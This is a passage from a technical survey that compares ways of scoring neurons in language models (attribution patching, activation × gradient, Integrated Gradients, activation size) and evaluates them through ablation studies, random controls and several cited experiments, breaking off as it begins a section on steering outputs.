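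But much of this gap came from how many filters each method left in each layer. When the researchers trained networks of the same shapes from scratch, the network with the shape chosen by the first-order score reached 88.2 percent, and those with randomly chosen shapes averaged 77.9 percent. More than half of the 18-point gap remained even though these networks had inherited no filters. A score can therefore do well in a pruning test because it divides the cuts sensibly between layers, even if it doesn't identify the right units within them.

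### Single neurons in language models

Kramár and colleagues tested single MLP neurons in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, treating each neuron at each token position as a unit. They used activations after the nonlinearity because the model's output is closer to linear in those than in the values before the nonlinearity. They estimated each unit's effect with attribution patching. To measure the true effect, they replaced the neuron's activation with its value on a second prompt and took the absolute change in the log probability of the correct next token. In one pair of prompts, the model had to name Barcelona's country on the first, and the second was about Beijing.

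They counted how many forward passes it takes to find the neurons with the largest effects by testing down the ranking, rather than computing a correlation. If nine of the ten neurons with the largest effects are among the first 30 in the ranking and the other is 200th, finding all ten takes 200 tests, plus the few passes needed to compute the scores. Ranking a neuron too high wastes one test, but ranking one of these ten too low is more serious because a researcher who stops early will miss it.

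Attribution patching needed fewer passes than any of the alternatives, which included testing neurons in a random order, testing blocks of neurons and then the members of the strongest blocks, and estimating each neuron's effect from random subsets. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated text. However, none of the alternatives ranked neurons by activation or by the difference in activation between the prompts. The experiment therefore shows that the product is far better than an uninformed search, but not how much the gradient contributes to this. It also tests only how well the estimates rank the neurons, not how accurate their sizes are.

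The worst misses among neurons occurred when a neuron's direct effect on the output was partly cancelled by its indirect effect through later layers. For example, a neuron with a direct effect of 5 and an indirect effect of −4 has a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 25 percent, the two estimates cancel completely and the neuron scores zero.

To correct this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute scores. In a model with 11 layers, if the whole indirect effect passes through one layer, blocking that layer gives a score of 5, while blocking any other still gives zero. The method divides the total by 10 rather than 11 because blocking the neuron's own layer always gives zero. The neuron's score rises from 0 to 0.5, which is still too low but moves it well up the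 ranking.

The method corrected three large misses in Pythia-12B on the Barcelona prompt. For two of the missed neurons, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as the total effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. The correction helps less over many prompts, because a neuron's effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another. Kramár and colleagues recommend plain attribution patching for scoring neurons over a set of prompts.

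Attention units needed a different correction. Each head compares a query vector with key vectors to decide which tokens to attend to, and the gradient often missed important queries and keys because the attention was saturated. Kramár and colleagues therefore computed the new attention weights exactly and used the gradient only for the rest of the model. On the Barcelona prompt, this removed most of the misses among attention units.

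They also check what the ranking might have missed. They replace the activations of random subsets of the remaining units and compare the average effect of subsets that contain a given unit with that of subsets that do not. From these differences they calculate an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any unit outside the top of the ranking.

Researchers often test only the neurons with the highest scores. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) looks for neurons that keep a model repeating itself. In three of its four models, the researchers scored every MLP neuron in a chosen layer by activation times the gradient of the repeated token's log probability, then set the top neurons to zero and let the model generate text. Testing only the top neurons catches those that scored too high but misses any that scored too low.

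### Whole blocks are harder to predict

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, compared attribution patching with relevance patching, which takes the gradient in a partly linearized copy of the model. They used eight language models and 100 pairs of sentences in which one person gives another an object, with the two people's roles swapped in the second sentence. The target was the difference between the logits of the two names. The table gives the mean Pearson correlation with the true effects of replacement over the eight models, with the lowest and highest values:

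| Component | Attribution patching | Relevance patching |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.61 (0.23 to 0.75) | 0.84 (0.55 to 0.97) |
| Attention output | 0.82 (0.40 to 0.98) | 0.91 (0.57 to 0.99) |
| MLP output | 0.48 (0.01 to 0.91) | 0.93 (0.62 to 0.99) |

The plain estimate was least reliable for MLP outputs. In GPT-2 Large, its correlation was 0.006, compared with 0.956 for relevance patching. In GPT-2 small, it was especially unreliable for the first MLP. One badly estimated block can greatly lower a Pearson correlation, so a low value does not mean that every estimate was wrong.

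These results do not cover single neurons, because Jafari and colleagues summed the scores over all the entries of a component's output and compared only the totals. A correction that improves the estimate when a whole block changes can also make it worse for the small change that one neuron makes.

Kramár and colleagues analyze a simple case of this, in which the model only scales a vector to length 1, as RMSNorm does up to a constant. Replacing the vector (1, 0) with (0, 1) changes the true output to (0, 1). Freezing the denominator, as relevance patching does, gives exactly this output, while the ordinary gradient gives (1, 1). Replacing (1, 0) with (0.9, 0) leaves the true output at (1, 0). Here the ordinary gradient is exactly right, while the frozen version gives (0.9, 0). Kramár and colleagues expect freezing to be unhelpful for nearly all the units they tested, because each is small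 relative to the whole residual stream.

### Effects too small to rank

Most neurons have so little effect that it may be impossible to rank them correctly. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) ablated MLP neurons in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and measured the change in the model's loss on its own written reasoning. The median effect of a single neuron was 0.000024. A sham change about the size of a rounding error moved the loss by 0.0001, about four times as much.

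Mishra then split the prompts into two halves and ranked the neurons by effect on each half. The rankings had a correlation of 0.059, so even the true effects measured on one half could not predict those on the other. The correlation was 0.367 for groups of 30 neurons and 0.781 for groups of 100. No score could have correlated well with the effects of single neurons in this test. A score could still find a few neurons with large effects, especially when the target is a single prediction and not the average loss over a long text. Kramár and colleagues counted the tests needed to find the top neurons, which avoids ranking the rest.

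*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph*, which selects training text by neuron activity, had the same difficulty with Qwen3-1.7B, because switching off one neuron changed the loss by almost nothing. To check "impact", its measure based on activation size, against the change in loss, the paper instead compares 122 bins of neurons with similar ranks in their layers. The correlation between a bin's average impact and the change in loss was 0.71. Switching off the top 0.8 percent of neurons changed the loss 159 times as much as switching off neurons in the middle of the ranking, so the few highest bins probably account for much of this correlation.

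Removing neurons in groups makes the effects measurable. But in 90 percent of Mishra's groups of 100 neurons, removing the whole group raised the loss, even though the effects of removing each neuron alone added up to a decrease. Mishra attributes this to neurons canceling one another. However, the individual effects added up to a decrease in all 50 groups, and most of them were below the measurement floor, so a small rounding error in the same direction, repeated 100 times, could have produced the same pattern.

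## Which score finds groups of neurons that carry a language model's behavior

A score that predicts the effect of removing one neuron can miss neurons that perform the same function, such as the six that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". In the most direct comparison of scores for finding such groups, Shilov and colleagues ran the same search on Llama-3.1-8B with eight scores. Using activation × gradient, the search found groups that explained 9.94 percent of prompts, compared with 2.72 percent using activation size alone. Gradient-based scores also do better in tests on factual recall and on sparse autoencoders, but activation size often does better than plain activation × gradient when researchers switch off a large share of a model's neurons at once.

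### From scores to groups

The search starts from ten million prompts, half from educational web pages and the rest from Wikipedia and mathematical text. On each prompt, the researchers score every neuron at the final position and keep the top five in each of the first 30 layers. They leave out the last two layers, where high scores are spread across more neurons.

They then build a graph in which each neuron is a node. They connect two neurons if both make the top five on at least five of the same prompts, and if that count is at least eight standard deviations above what chance would predict. The raw count alone would be misleading, because two neurons that each score highly on many prompts will often coincide without working together. For example, two unrelated neurons that each make the top five on 1 percent of a million prompts should coincide on about 100 prompts, with a standard deviation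 of about 10. They would need to coincide on at least 180 to be connected.

The Leiden algorithm divides the graph into communities, groups of neurons with strong connections to one another. A resolution setting controls how finely it divides the graph. No single setting suits every behavior, so the researchers use six and pool the results. They discard communities of more than 128 neurons and set aside 17 "always-on" neurons, which rank in the top five on more than 20 percent of prompts.

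Up to this point, the search relies on estimates. The researchers then test the communities on another ten million prompts by setting neurons to zero at the final position. A community explains a prompt if it passes three tests within the same set of layers, which can be all or only some of the layers it spans:

| Neurons set to zero in those layers | KL divergence from the normal prediction |
|---|---|
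| The community | At least 0.7 |
| All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |
| All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |

The first test checks for necessity, the second checks that the layers matter for the prediction at all, and the third checks for sufficiency. If the model is almost certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.7 means that ablation cuts that token's probability to about 50 percent, and a divergence of 0.2 means that it falls to about 82 percent.

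"Explains" is used in a weak sense here, because a community only has to pass the tests in one layer while the rest of the model runs as usual. In the full experiment, communities explained 10.3 percent of prompts, but only 3.3 percent when the researchers required a single community to pass across at least 12 layers at once. The unexplained prompts may depend on computations that involve many neurons, but the search may also have missed some small groups.

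Most of the communities have a narrow function. A language model classified them, putting 42.3 percent under common phrases, such as "each other", and 19.5 percent under lowering the probability of particular words. For example, two neurons in one layer suppress the word "fraction". Only 2.9 percent of communities dealt with grammar, but they covered 15.3 percent of the prompts that the classified communities explained. Shilov and colleagues warn that some of these labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

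### The same search with eight scores

For the comparison, the researchers built each graph from one million prompts and tested all the resulting communities on the same 852,263 prompts. Only the score that picked the top five neurons in each layer changed. The table gives the share of prompts that up to 10,000 communities explained, with the researchers adding at each step the community that explained the most new prompts:

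| Score | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction's log probability | 9.94% |
| Standardized activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient, with the actual next token as target | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient, with the margin between the top two predictions as target | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Output-weighted activation | 2.74% |
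| Activation | 2.72% |
| Standardized activation | 2.53% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.91% |

All the scores use absolute values. The activation and the gradient both help the product, but the gradient helps more, because it gave more than twice the coverage of activation when each was used alone.

Most of Input X Gradient's advantage comes from the cosine between a neuron's outgoing vector and the gradient at the residual stream. Within a layer, output-weighted activation differs from Input X Gradient only in lacking this cosine, and adding it raised coverage from 2.74 to 9.94 percent. In this search, knowing how much a neuron adds to the residual stream was of little use without knowing whether the prediction depends on the direction of that addition.

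The choice of target changed the results by at most 1.2 points. The best target was the closest to what the causal tests measure, a change in the model's own prediction. The token that follows in the text may be one to which the model gave a low probability, and the margin between the top two predictions misses neurons that raise or lower both together.

The comparison favors activation × gradient in some ways. The tests set neurons to zero, which is also the score's reference value. Under mean ablation, ablating a neuron whose activation is always near 2.0 would have little effect, and scores based on deviations from the mean might do better. All the runs also used the same set of always-on neurons, probably the set that activation × gradient had identified.

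Coverage also measures the whole search, not just the ranking of neurons on each prompt. A ranking could put important neurons at the top and still give low coverage if the same neurons ranked highly on so many prompts that no distinct groups emerged. Activation may have this problem, since some neurons are strongly active on almost any text. Its coverage of 2.72 percent therefore does not mean that the most active neurons were unimportant on the other 97 percent of prompts.

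### Shuffled communities are not random neurons

Shilov and colleagues created the shuffled baseline by swapping neurons within each layer between the communities that explained at least one prompt. A community with two neurons in layer 5 and one in layer 12 still had two in layer 5 and one in layer 12, but these neurons now came from other communities. Each neuron also appeared in as many communities as before.

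The first ten shuffled communities explained less than 0.2 percent of prompts, and up to 10,000 of them explained 2.91 percent. The original communities contained the same neurons but explained 9.94 percent, so most of their coverage depended on which neurons were grouped together.

All three activation scores did slightly worse than the shuffled communities, but this does not show that activation is worse than chance. Activation × gradient had already selected every neuron in the shuffled communities, and each neuron came from a community that had passed the causal tests. Some of these neurons may each account for nearly all of a layer's contribution, so a shuffled community containing one could pass regardless of its other members. Comparing activation with chance would have required picking five neurons at random from each layer and running the rest of the search on those.

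### Known arithmetic neurons

Shilov and colleagues also compared the ranking, without any grouping, against neurons that other researchers had found with a different method. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B answers sums and questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. The MLP in layer 18 does much of the addition for months, weekdays and plain numbers.

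Feucht and colleagues first looked for a small subspace of the residual stream that carries the answer. If they had the right subspace, copying only the part of the residual stream vector in that subspace from one prompt to another would change the model's answer accordingly. They then looked for neurons that write to this subspace. For each neuron in layer 18, they projected the outgoing vector onto the subspace and divided the projection's length by the vector's full length. For the addition subspace, 28 neurons had a ratio above 0.4.

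Setting these 28 neurons to zero lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent. When Feucht and colleagues instead kept the 28 and zeroed the other neurons in the layer, accuracy fell only to 86 percent. The same procedure gave 26 neurons for questions about hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays, and nearly all of these were among the 28.

Shilov and colleagues ranked the neurons in layer 18 by their average absolute Input X Gradient score on 256 prompts of each kind. They then counted how many of the known neurons were in the top 40:

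| Prompts | Known neurons | In the top 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Hours | 26 | 20 (77%) |
| Months | 16 | 13 (81%) |
| Weekdays | 15 | 14 (93%) |

The layer has 14,336 neurons, so 40 drawn at random would include 0.08 of the 28 addition neurons on average. The overlap is impressive because the two methods use different information. Once Feucht and colleagues had the subspace, they selected neurons by their weights alone, while the Input X Gradient score depends on how active each neuron is on the prompts.

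These disagreements may not be errors in the score. Some of the 11 addition neurons it missed may point in the right direction but activate only weakly. Some of the 23 other neurons in the top 40 may also help with addition, because Feucht and colleagues suspect that their threshold excluded neurons needed for large numbers.

The check does not include a ranking by activation, so it does not show that the gradient was necessary. However, one of the 28 neurons, which responds to sums of two even numbers, would rank near the bottom by mean activation because its activation is always negative. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed this neuron and a counterpart that responds to odd sums, probability shifted from the correct answer to neighboring answers of the wrong parity.

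The large-scale search also found an addition community of eight neurons in layers 18 and 19, without anyone specifying addition as a task.

### Neurons for single facts

An earlier test compared gradients and activation on factual recall. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons in BERT that support particular facts, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland. They gave the model several sentences with the answer missing, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and scored each MLP neuron by applying Integrated Gradients to the probability of the correct answer.

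For each sentence, they kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth as high as the top neuron. They then kept only those that appeared for most of the sentences about the same fact, to filter out neurons that respond to the wording. The baseline applied the same steps to each neuron's activation. Over 27,738 facts, the two methods gave sets of similar size but with very different effects:

| Measure | Integrated Gradients | Activation |
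|---|---|---|
| Average neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Change in the correct answer's probability after zeroing them | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change after doubling their activations | +31.17% | −1.27% |
| Neurons shared by two facts of the same kind | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts of different kinds | 0.09 | 1.92 |

About half of the neurons that activation selected for one fact were also selected for an unrelated fact. Their average activation was 2.47 on sentences that contained both halves of a fact and 2.24 on random sentences, compared with 0.49 and −0.02 for the neurons selected by Integrated Gradients. Activation had mostly selected neurons that are strongly active on almost any text, and filtering by wording could not remove them because they appear for every wording.

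The experiment does not test the plain product of activation and gradient. Dai and colleagues define their score by moving one neuron at a time from zero to its actual value, which would give the exact effect of ablating that neuron. But they report that scoring a fact with nine sentences takes 13.3 seconds on average. At 20 steps for each of BERT's 36,864 MLP neurons, moving them one by one would take about 6.6 million gradient computations across the nine sentences. They therefore probably moved many neurons together, in which case the scores only approximate the individual effects.

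Later studies have used the same method to look for neurons connected with bias, language and culture. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) replaces Integrated Gradients with activation × gradient, because repeated passes take a lot of compute in models with 4 to 20 billion parameters.

Dai and colleagues did not compare their neurons with random ones. *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models* (Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) made that comparison in three small language models, also using Integrated Gradients. The results depended heavily on the task. On fact-checking, zeroing the top 100 neurons in OPT-125m left 67.8 percent of predictions unchanged, compared with 99.9 percent for 100 random neurons. On commonsense questions, zeroing either set changed no more than 1 percent of predictions. In Pythia-410m, zeroing the top neurons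 had little effect on any of the three tasks.

Yu and colleagues also zeroed every neuron but one. In OPT-125m, 88.0 percent of fact-checking predictions stayed the same when they kept the top neuron, and 87.0 percent did when they kept a random one. A single neuron seemed nearly sufficient only because these predictions hardly depended on the MLPs. The second of Shilov and colleagues' three tests rules out such cases.

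### Features of a sparse autoencoder

Another comparison, in *Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), applies the plain product to the learned features, or latents, of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. The method, GradSAE, multiplies each latent's activation by the gradient of the model's output with respect to that activation, then averages over the tokens of the prompt. The baseline is the latent's mean activation.

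They used an autoencoder for layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B Instruct and questions about short passages of text. Only questions that the model had answered correctly were included, so accuracy started at 100 percent. They then set the top latents to zero at every token:

| Latents set to zero | Accuracy, mean activation | Accuracy, activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
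| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| Half of the active latents (about 51) | 53.4% | 30.6% |

Ten latents chosen with the gradient did slightly more damage than about 51 chosen by mean activation. The gap was larger in later layers. In layer 20, removing the highest-ranked half of the active latents left accuracy at 73.8 percent when they were ranked by activation and 9.1 percent when they were ranked by input times gradient. In layer 31, the figures were 69.5 and 6.5 percent. Removing the lowest-ranked half had almost no effect with either ranking.

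Only 18 percent of the latents in the top half by activation were also in the top half by the product. For two questions about the same passage, the top halves overlapped by 90 percent when ranked by mean activation and by 50 percent when ranked by the product. The two prompts were mostly identical, so activation mainly reflected the passage, while the gradient also reflected the answer.

Shu and colleagues then replaced the top ten latents for one question with those for another question about the same passage. The model gave the second question's answer 8.0 percent of the time with latents chosen by the product and 4.6 percent with latents chosen by activation. The gradient helped here too, but neither ranking gave much control over the answer.

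These numbers may not hold for neurons. The latents represent the residual stream, so removing one removes information that came from all the earlier layers, not just from one MLP. Most latents are also inactive on any given input, so zero is a natural reference value for a latent but not for a neuron whose activation stays near 2.0.

The two rankings came in the same order on an autoencoder for Llama 3 8B Instruct, but the gap was smaller. When the researchers removed half of the active latents, accuracy fell to 65.7 percent with the activation ranking and 48.6 percent with the product ranking. Most of the accuracy figures for this model are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that the test used few questions.

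### Switching off many neurons at once

Researchers also use these scores to run language models with less computation, by finding the many neurons that a model can do without on the current input. In 2026, Song, Yin and colleagues tested several scores for this purpose in *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*. For every token the model generated, they scored its MLP neurons and attention heads, kept a fixed percentage in each layer and set the rest to zero.

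The table gives results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The measure is BLEU, which counts overlapping words between the model's answer and a reference answer. With everything active, Phi-2 scored 33.9 and Llama-3-8B scored 26.5. The Phi-2 columns cover tests in which the researchers switched off MLP neurons only:

| Score | Phi-2, 10% kept | Phi-2, 50% kept | Llama, 50% kept | Llama, 90% kept |
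|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of activation | 12.2 | 24.1 | 13.6 | 15.0 |
| Activation × gradient, signed | 16.2 | 20.2 | 4.2 | 20.7 |
| Activation × gradient, absolute | – | – | 10.1 | 18.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.2 | 21.9 | – | – |
| Corrected activation × gradient | 22.7 | 33.2 | 24.5 | 29.3 |

At 50 percent, activation size did better than the uncorrected product in both models. Taking the product's absolute value helped in Llama, probably because under the signed ranking, all the neurons that oppose the target are switched off before any that support it. The absolute product still did worse than activation size. Integrated Gradients did only slightly better than the signed product in Phi-2, so measuring the gradient along a path does not solve the problem.

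The product did better than activation size when the researchers kept only 10 or 20 percent of Phi-2's MLP neurons. This fits the other experiments, since a score does well with a small set by finding the most important neurons, while keeping half of them depends more on how the score ranks neurons of moderate importance.

Each score estimates the effect of switching off one neuron while all the others stay on. Song and colleagues point out that switching off neurons in one layer changes the activations and gradients in later layers. It also changes the gradients of the other neurons in the same layer. A neuron with a low score in the intact model may therefore become important once thousands of others are off.

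A second-order Taylor approximation shows why the size of the group matters. For a set of neurons that go to zero together,

drop in *F* ≈ Σᵢ *h*ᵢ · ∂*F*/∂*h*ᵢ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ *h*ᵢ*h*ⱼ · ∂²*F*/∂*h*ᵢ∂*h*ⱼ

The first sum adds up the Input X Gradient scores. The second has a term for every pair of neurons, which the scores leave out. Six neurons form 15 pairs, but half of the 10,240 MLP neurons in one layer of Phi-2 form about 13 million. Even if each interaction is tiny, together they can outweigh the scores. More accurate estimates for single neurons would not fix this. In Mishra's groups of 100 neurons, removing a whole group typically had about a tenth of the effect predicted by summing the measured individual effects.

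Scoring neurons by activation size has the advantage that removing the lowest-scoring ones keeps each change to the residual stream small, whatever the gradients are. Input X gradient doesn't ensure this, because it gives a neuron with an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.01 the same score as one with an activation of 0.1 and a gradient of 1. If their outgoing vectors are equally long, zeroing the first neuron moves the residual stream 100 times as far as zeroing the second. Zeroing thousands of neurons like the first can take the model to a state where the original gradients no longer apply.

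One remedy would be to work through the model layer by layer, switching off some neurons and recomputing the scores for the later layers each time. Song and colleagues reject this as too expensive and propose adding a term to each score instead:

corrected score = *h*ᵢ · ∂*F*/∂*h*ᵢ + ½ · ∣*h*ᵢ∣ · ‖*G*‖

Here *G* is the list of gradients for all the neurons in the layer, and ‖*G*‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The correction raises the scores of strongly active neurons, even if their gradients are close to zero.

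The corrected score had the best result in every column of the table. It also did best when Qwen2.5-7B had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. With 70 percent of neurons and attention heads active, accuracy was 55 percent with the corrected score, 39 percent with activation size and 32 percent with the signed product. The full model's accuracy was 77 percent.

The theory behind the correction is weaker than these results. The proof bounds the error from switching off neuron *i* by ∣*h*ᵢ∣ · ‖*G*‖, assuming that the gradients in the layer stay the same. Under that assumption, that error is exactly ∣*h*ᵢ · ∂*F*/∂*h*ᵢ∣, because only one activation changes. In a layer of 10,240 neurons, ‖*G*‖ is about 100 times as large as a typical gradient, so the bound is usually far too high. The proof also assumes that the scores in one layer have the same sum as those in a later layer, which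 the ordinary gradient does not guarantee in a transformer.

The size of the correction also makes its success hard to explain. Fewer than 400 neurons in a layer can have a gradient larger than a twentieth of ‖*G*‖, because the squares of the gradients add up to ‖*G*‖². For at least 9,840 of the 10,240 neurons in a Phi-2 layer, the original score is therefore at most a tenth of the correction. The corrected score should rank these neurons in nearly the same order as activation size. Yet with half of the MLP neurons kept, the corrected score reached 33.2 and activation size only 24.1. A few hundred neurons with large gradients might explain the difference, or the runs might have differed in some other way.

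BLEU is also a rough measure of what the model can still do. In one example from the appendix to *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*, the BLEU score of an answer about eating watermelon seeds fell from 6.73 to 1.70 when the researchers switched off 10 percent of the neurons, but the answer remained fluent and truthful.

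## Random neurons as a control, and whether high-scoring neurons change behavior

If zeroing 100 high-scoring neurons halves a model's accuracy, those neurons may drive its answers, or zeroing any 100 neurons might do the same damage. To find out, researchers also zero 100 randomly chosen neurons and compare the results. Zeroing high-scoring neurons usually does far more damage. This is only weak evidence for a score, because most neurons have almost no effect on a given output, so even a poor ranking can beat a random one.

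### Drawing the random neurons

A random control rules out the possibility that any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. What "the same size" means depends on how researchers draw the neurons:

| Draw | What stays the same | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Number of neurons | Any 100 neurons would do |
| Layer-matched | Number of neurons in each layer | Any neurons in these layers would do |
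| Activation-matched | Number in each layer and size of each contribution, ∣*h*∣ · ‖*v*‖ | Any equally active neurons in these layers would do |

Drawing neurons uniformly at random from the whole model gives the simplest control, but also the easiest one for the selected neurons to beat. Suppose the 100 selected neurons all lie in the last four of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers. A uniform draw puts only about 12 of its 100 neurons there, so a difference in effect between the two sets may come from the choice of layers rather than the choice of neurons. A layer-matched draw avoids this problem by taking all 100 from those four layers. The shuffled communities of Shilov and colleagues also keep the layers fixed.

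Random neurons are also usually less active than selected ones. Zeroing a neuron moves the residual stream by ∣*h*∣ · ‖*v*‖. Suppose this distance is 2 for each selected neuron and 0.1 for each random one, and that all the neurons are in one layer, with roughly orthogonal outgoing vectors. Zeroing 100 selected neurons then moves the residual stream by about 20, while zeroing 100 random ones moves it by about 1. Zhu and colleagues' masking test has this problem.

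An activation-matched control pairs each selected neuron with a random one from the same layer that has nearly the same ∣*h*∣ · ‖*v*‖. At a given token position, the sizes of their Input X Gradient scores can then differ only through the cosine between each neuron's outgoing vector and the gradient. The control therefore tests what the gradient adds to activation.

Researchers need to test many random sets of neurons because the effects of neurons are so uneven. If one neuron in 1,000 matters, a random set of 100 has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one such neuron, so a single set will usually show no effect and occasionally a large one. Testing the same set on more prompts doesn't solve this, because the set could still be unusual. Testing many sets also gives a significance level. If the selected set were no different from a random one, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of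 having a larger effect than every one of 19 random sets, and a 1 in 100 chance with 99 sets.

### Why chance is a low bar

Random picks also give a chance level for tests without ablation, such as the overlap between a ranking's top 40 neurons and the 28 known addition neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. With 14,336 neurons in the layer, forty random picks hit

40 × 28 / 14,336 ≈ 0.08

of them on average. The chance of hitting at least one is 7.5 percent, and the chance of hitting two or more is about 0.3 percent. The 17 that Shilov and colleagues found with Input X Gradient are 218 times the average for random picks.

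A ranking can do much better than chance and still be poor. Suppose 100 of the 14,336 neurons each lower the target by 0.1 when zeroed, and the others do nothing. Zeroing 40 random neurons lowers the target by 0.03 on average. Zeroing the top 40 from a ranking that includes only four of the 100 lowers it by 0.4, about 14 times as much, but a perfect ranking would lower it by 4. The ratio to the random result is especially misleading because it becomes enormous as the random effect approaches zero, even when the selected neurons have only a modest effect.

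To show that the gradient is useful, a score has to beat a ranking by activation as well as a random control. Suppose that all 28 addition neurons were among the 1,400 most active neurons in the layer. Forty random picks from those 1,400 would include 0.8 of them on average, ten times the chance level, without using any information about the output.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, tested both baselines side by side. They gave three models multiple-choice questions on four tasks, including sentiment classification and commonsense reasoning. Their own score applies Integrated Gradients with 16 steps to the probability of the correct option relative to the other three. It selects "good" neurons, which support the correct answer, and "bad" neurons, which oppose it. To lower accuracy, they zeroed good neurons and doubled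 the activations of bad ones, changing 100 neurons in total. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, as a percentage of the intact model's accuracy:

| How the researchers chose the 100 neurons | Llama 2-7B | Baichuan 2-7B | Llama 2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their score, good and bad neurons | 51.4% | 54.2% | 33.0% |
| Their score, good neurons only | 42.1% | 46.0% | 22.8% |
| QRNCA, an earlier Integrated Gradients score | 30.3% | 18.7% | 4.0% |
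| Highest activation | No fall | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| At random | No fall | No fall | 0.4% |

In Llama 2-13B, QRNCA did ten times as much damage as random selection but about an eighth as much as the best method. Compared only with random selection, both methods would have looked successful. Activation did no better than chance here, although ranking neurons by activation size did much better than chance in the earlier test on Qwen3-1.7B. Whether activation beats chance seems to depend on the model, the number of neurons and the activation statistic.

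The figures in the first row are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues tried 11 mixtures of good and bad neurons and reported the best. They also did not test the plain product of activation and gradient.

### Suppressing high-scoring neurons

*Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* does test the plain product. The researchers scored units in seven open-weight models by activation times the gradient of the correct answer's probability, then averaged the signed scores over training questions for each of seven tasks. They zeroed the top 0.5 percent and measured performance on separate test questions. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of units drawn uniformly at random. These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

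| Task | Intact | Top 0.5% zeroed | Random 0.5% zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 83.0 | 0.0 | 80.0 |
| WMT19 (translation) | 74.2 | 0.0 | 71.9 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 66.9 | 0.0 | 50.4 |
| LexGLUE (US law) | 53.4 | 0.0 | 64.4 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 37.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| LEXam (Swiss law) | 35.0 | 0.0 | 9.8 |
| LexEval (Chinese law) | 25.0 | 0.0 | 46.4 |

The high-scoring units clearly matter more than random ones, and most of the other models show the same gap. But the effect of zeroing random units varies widely. It lowered Llama's score by 25 points on Swiss law and raised it by 21 points on Chinese law. In Qwen3-8B, it raised the Swiss law score from 14.2 to 43.6. The study reports one random result for each model and task, without a range, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between random draws.

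A model that scores zero on PIQA has probably stopped giving answers that the scoring program can recognize. If it had only lost knowledge, it could still guess and get about half of the two-option questions right. The same problem may explain why the intact Gemma-4-E4B model scored only 0.8 percent on PIQA, and why random zeroing sometimes improved a result. The test therefore shows that the model needs the high-scoring units to answer at all, but it doesn't show that these units carry its knowledge of law or physics.

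The control also contains a different mix of units from the selected set. The study includes attention outputs as well as MLP units, and its top 0.5 percent in Llama is 5,570 units. This fits a total of 1,114,112, the number of query, key and value outputs plus two units for every MLP neuron, one for each factor of its activation. By this count, about 82 percent of the units in a uniform draw come from MLPs, whereas the high-scoring units in Llama cluster in the queries and keys, which determine where attention goes. Zeroing thousands of random queries and keys might also do severe damage, and a uniform draw can't rule this out.

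A comparison across tasks is more informative, because units with high scores on a different task are likely to be active and influential too. In GPT-OSS-20B and the two Gemma models, zeroing one task's top units tended to leave performance on the other tasks intact. In the two Qwen3 models, it reduced performance on nearly every task to close to zero. In Llama, 2,055 of the 5,570 units were in the top 0.5 percent for all seven tasks. Zeroing only the top units that were not shared in this way lowered performance in all seven models mainly on the task that had supplied the scores.

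The effect also depends on how many units are zeroed. In most of the models, performance dropped only after the researchers had zeroed between 10 and 1,000 of the top units. Zeroing the top 1 percent brought performance on nearly all tasks close to zero, regardless of which task the scores came from, probably because the larger sets included more units that every task depends on.

Zeroing a few units can be enough to make a whole model fail. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) added noise to a model's input and ranked units by how much their activations changed. They then zeroed units from the top of the ranking until the model's perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, zeroing five units raised perplexity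 on Wikipedia text from 10.9 to about 1.5 million.

These units appear to be mostly entries of the MLP's output, not neurons in the sense used here. Still, they show how a selected set can beat random sets without being specific to the task. A random draw would almost never include one of the five units, and zeroing them would ruin performance on law, medicine and everything else. Researchers have to test the model on unrelated text as well to detect this general damage.

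### Steering the output

Steering changes activations to produce a particular output, which is a more specific test than making a model fail. One informal experiment on Gemma-2-2B used two prompts that ended in the same question. On one prompt, the model repeated the question, starting with "How". The other prompt put a short conversation before the question, and the model began to answer, starting with "Well". The target was the logit of "Well" minus the logit of "How".

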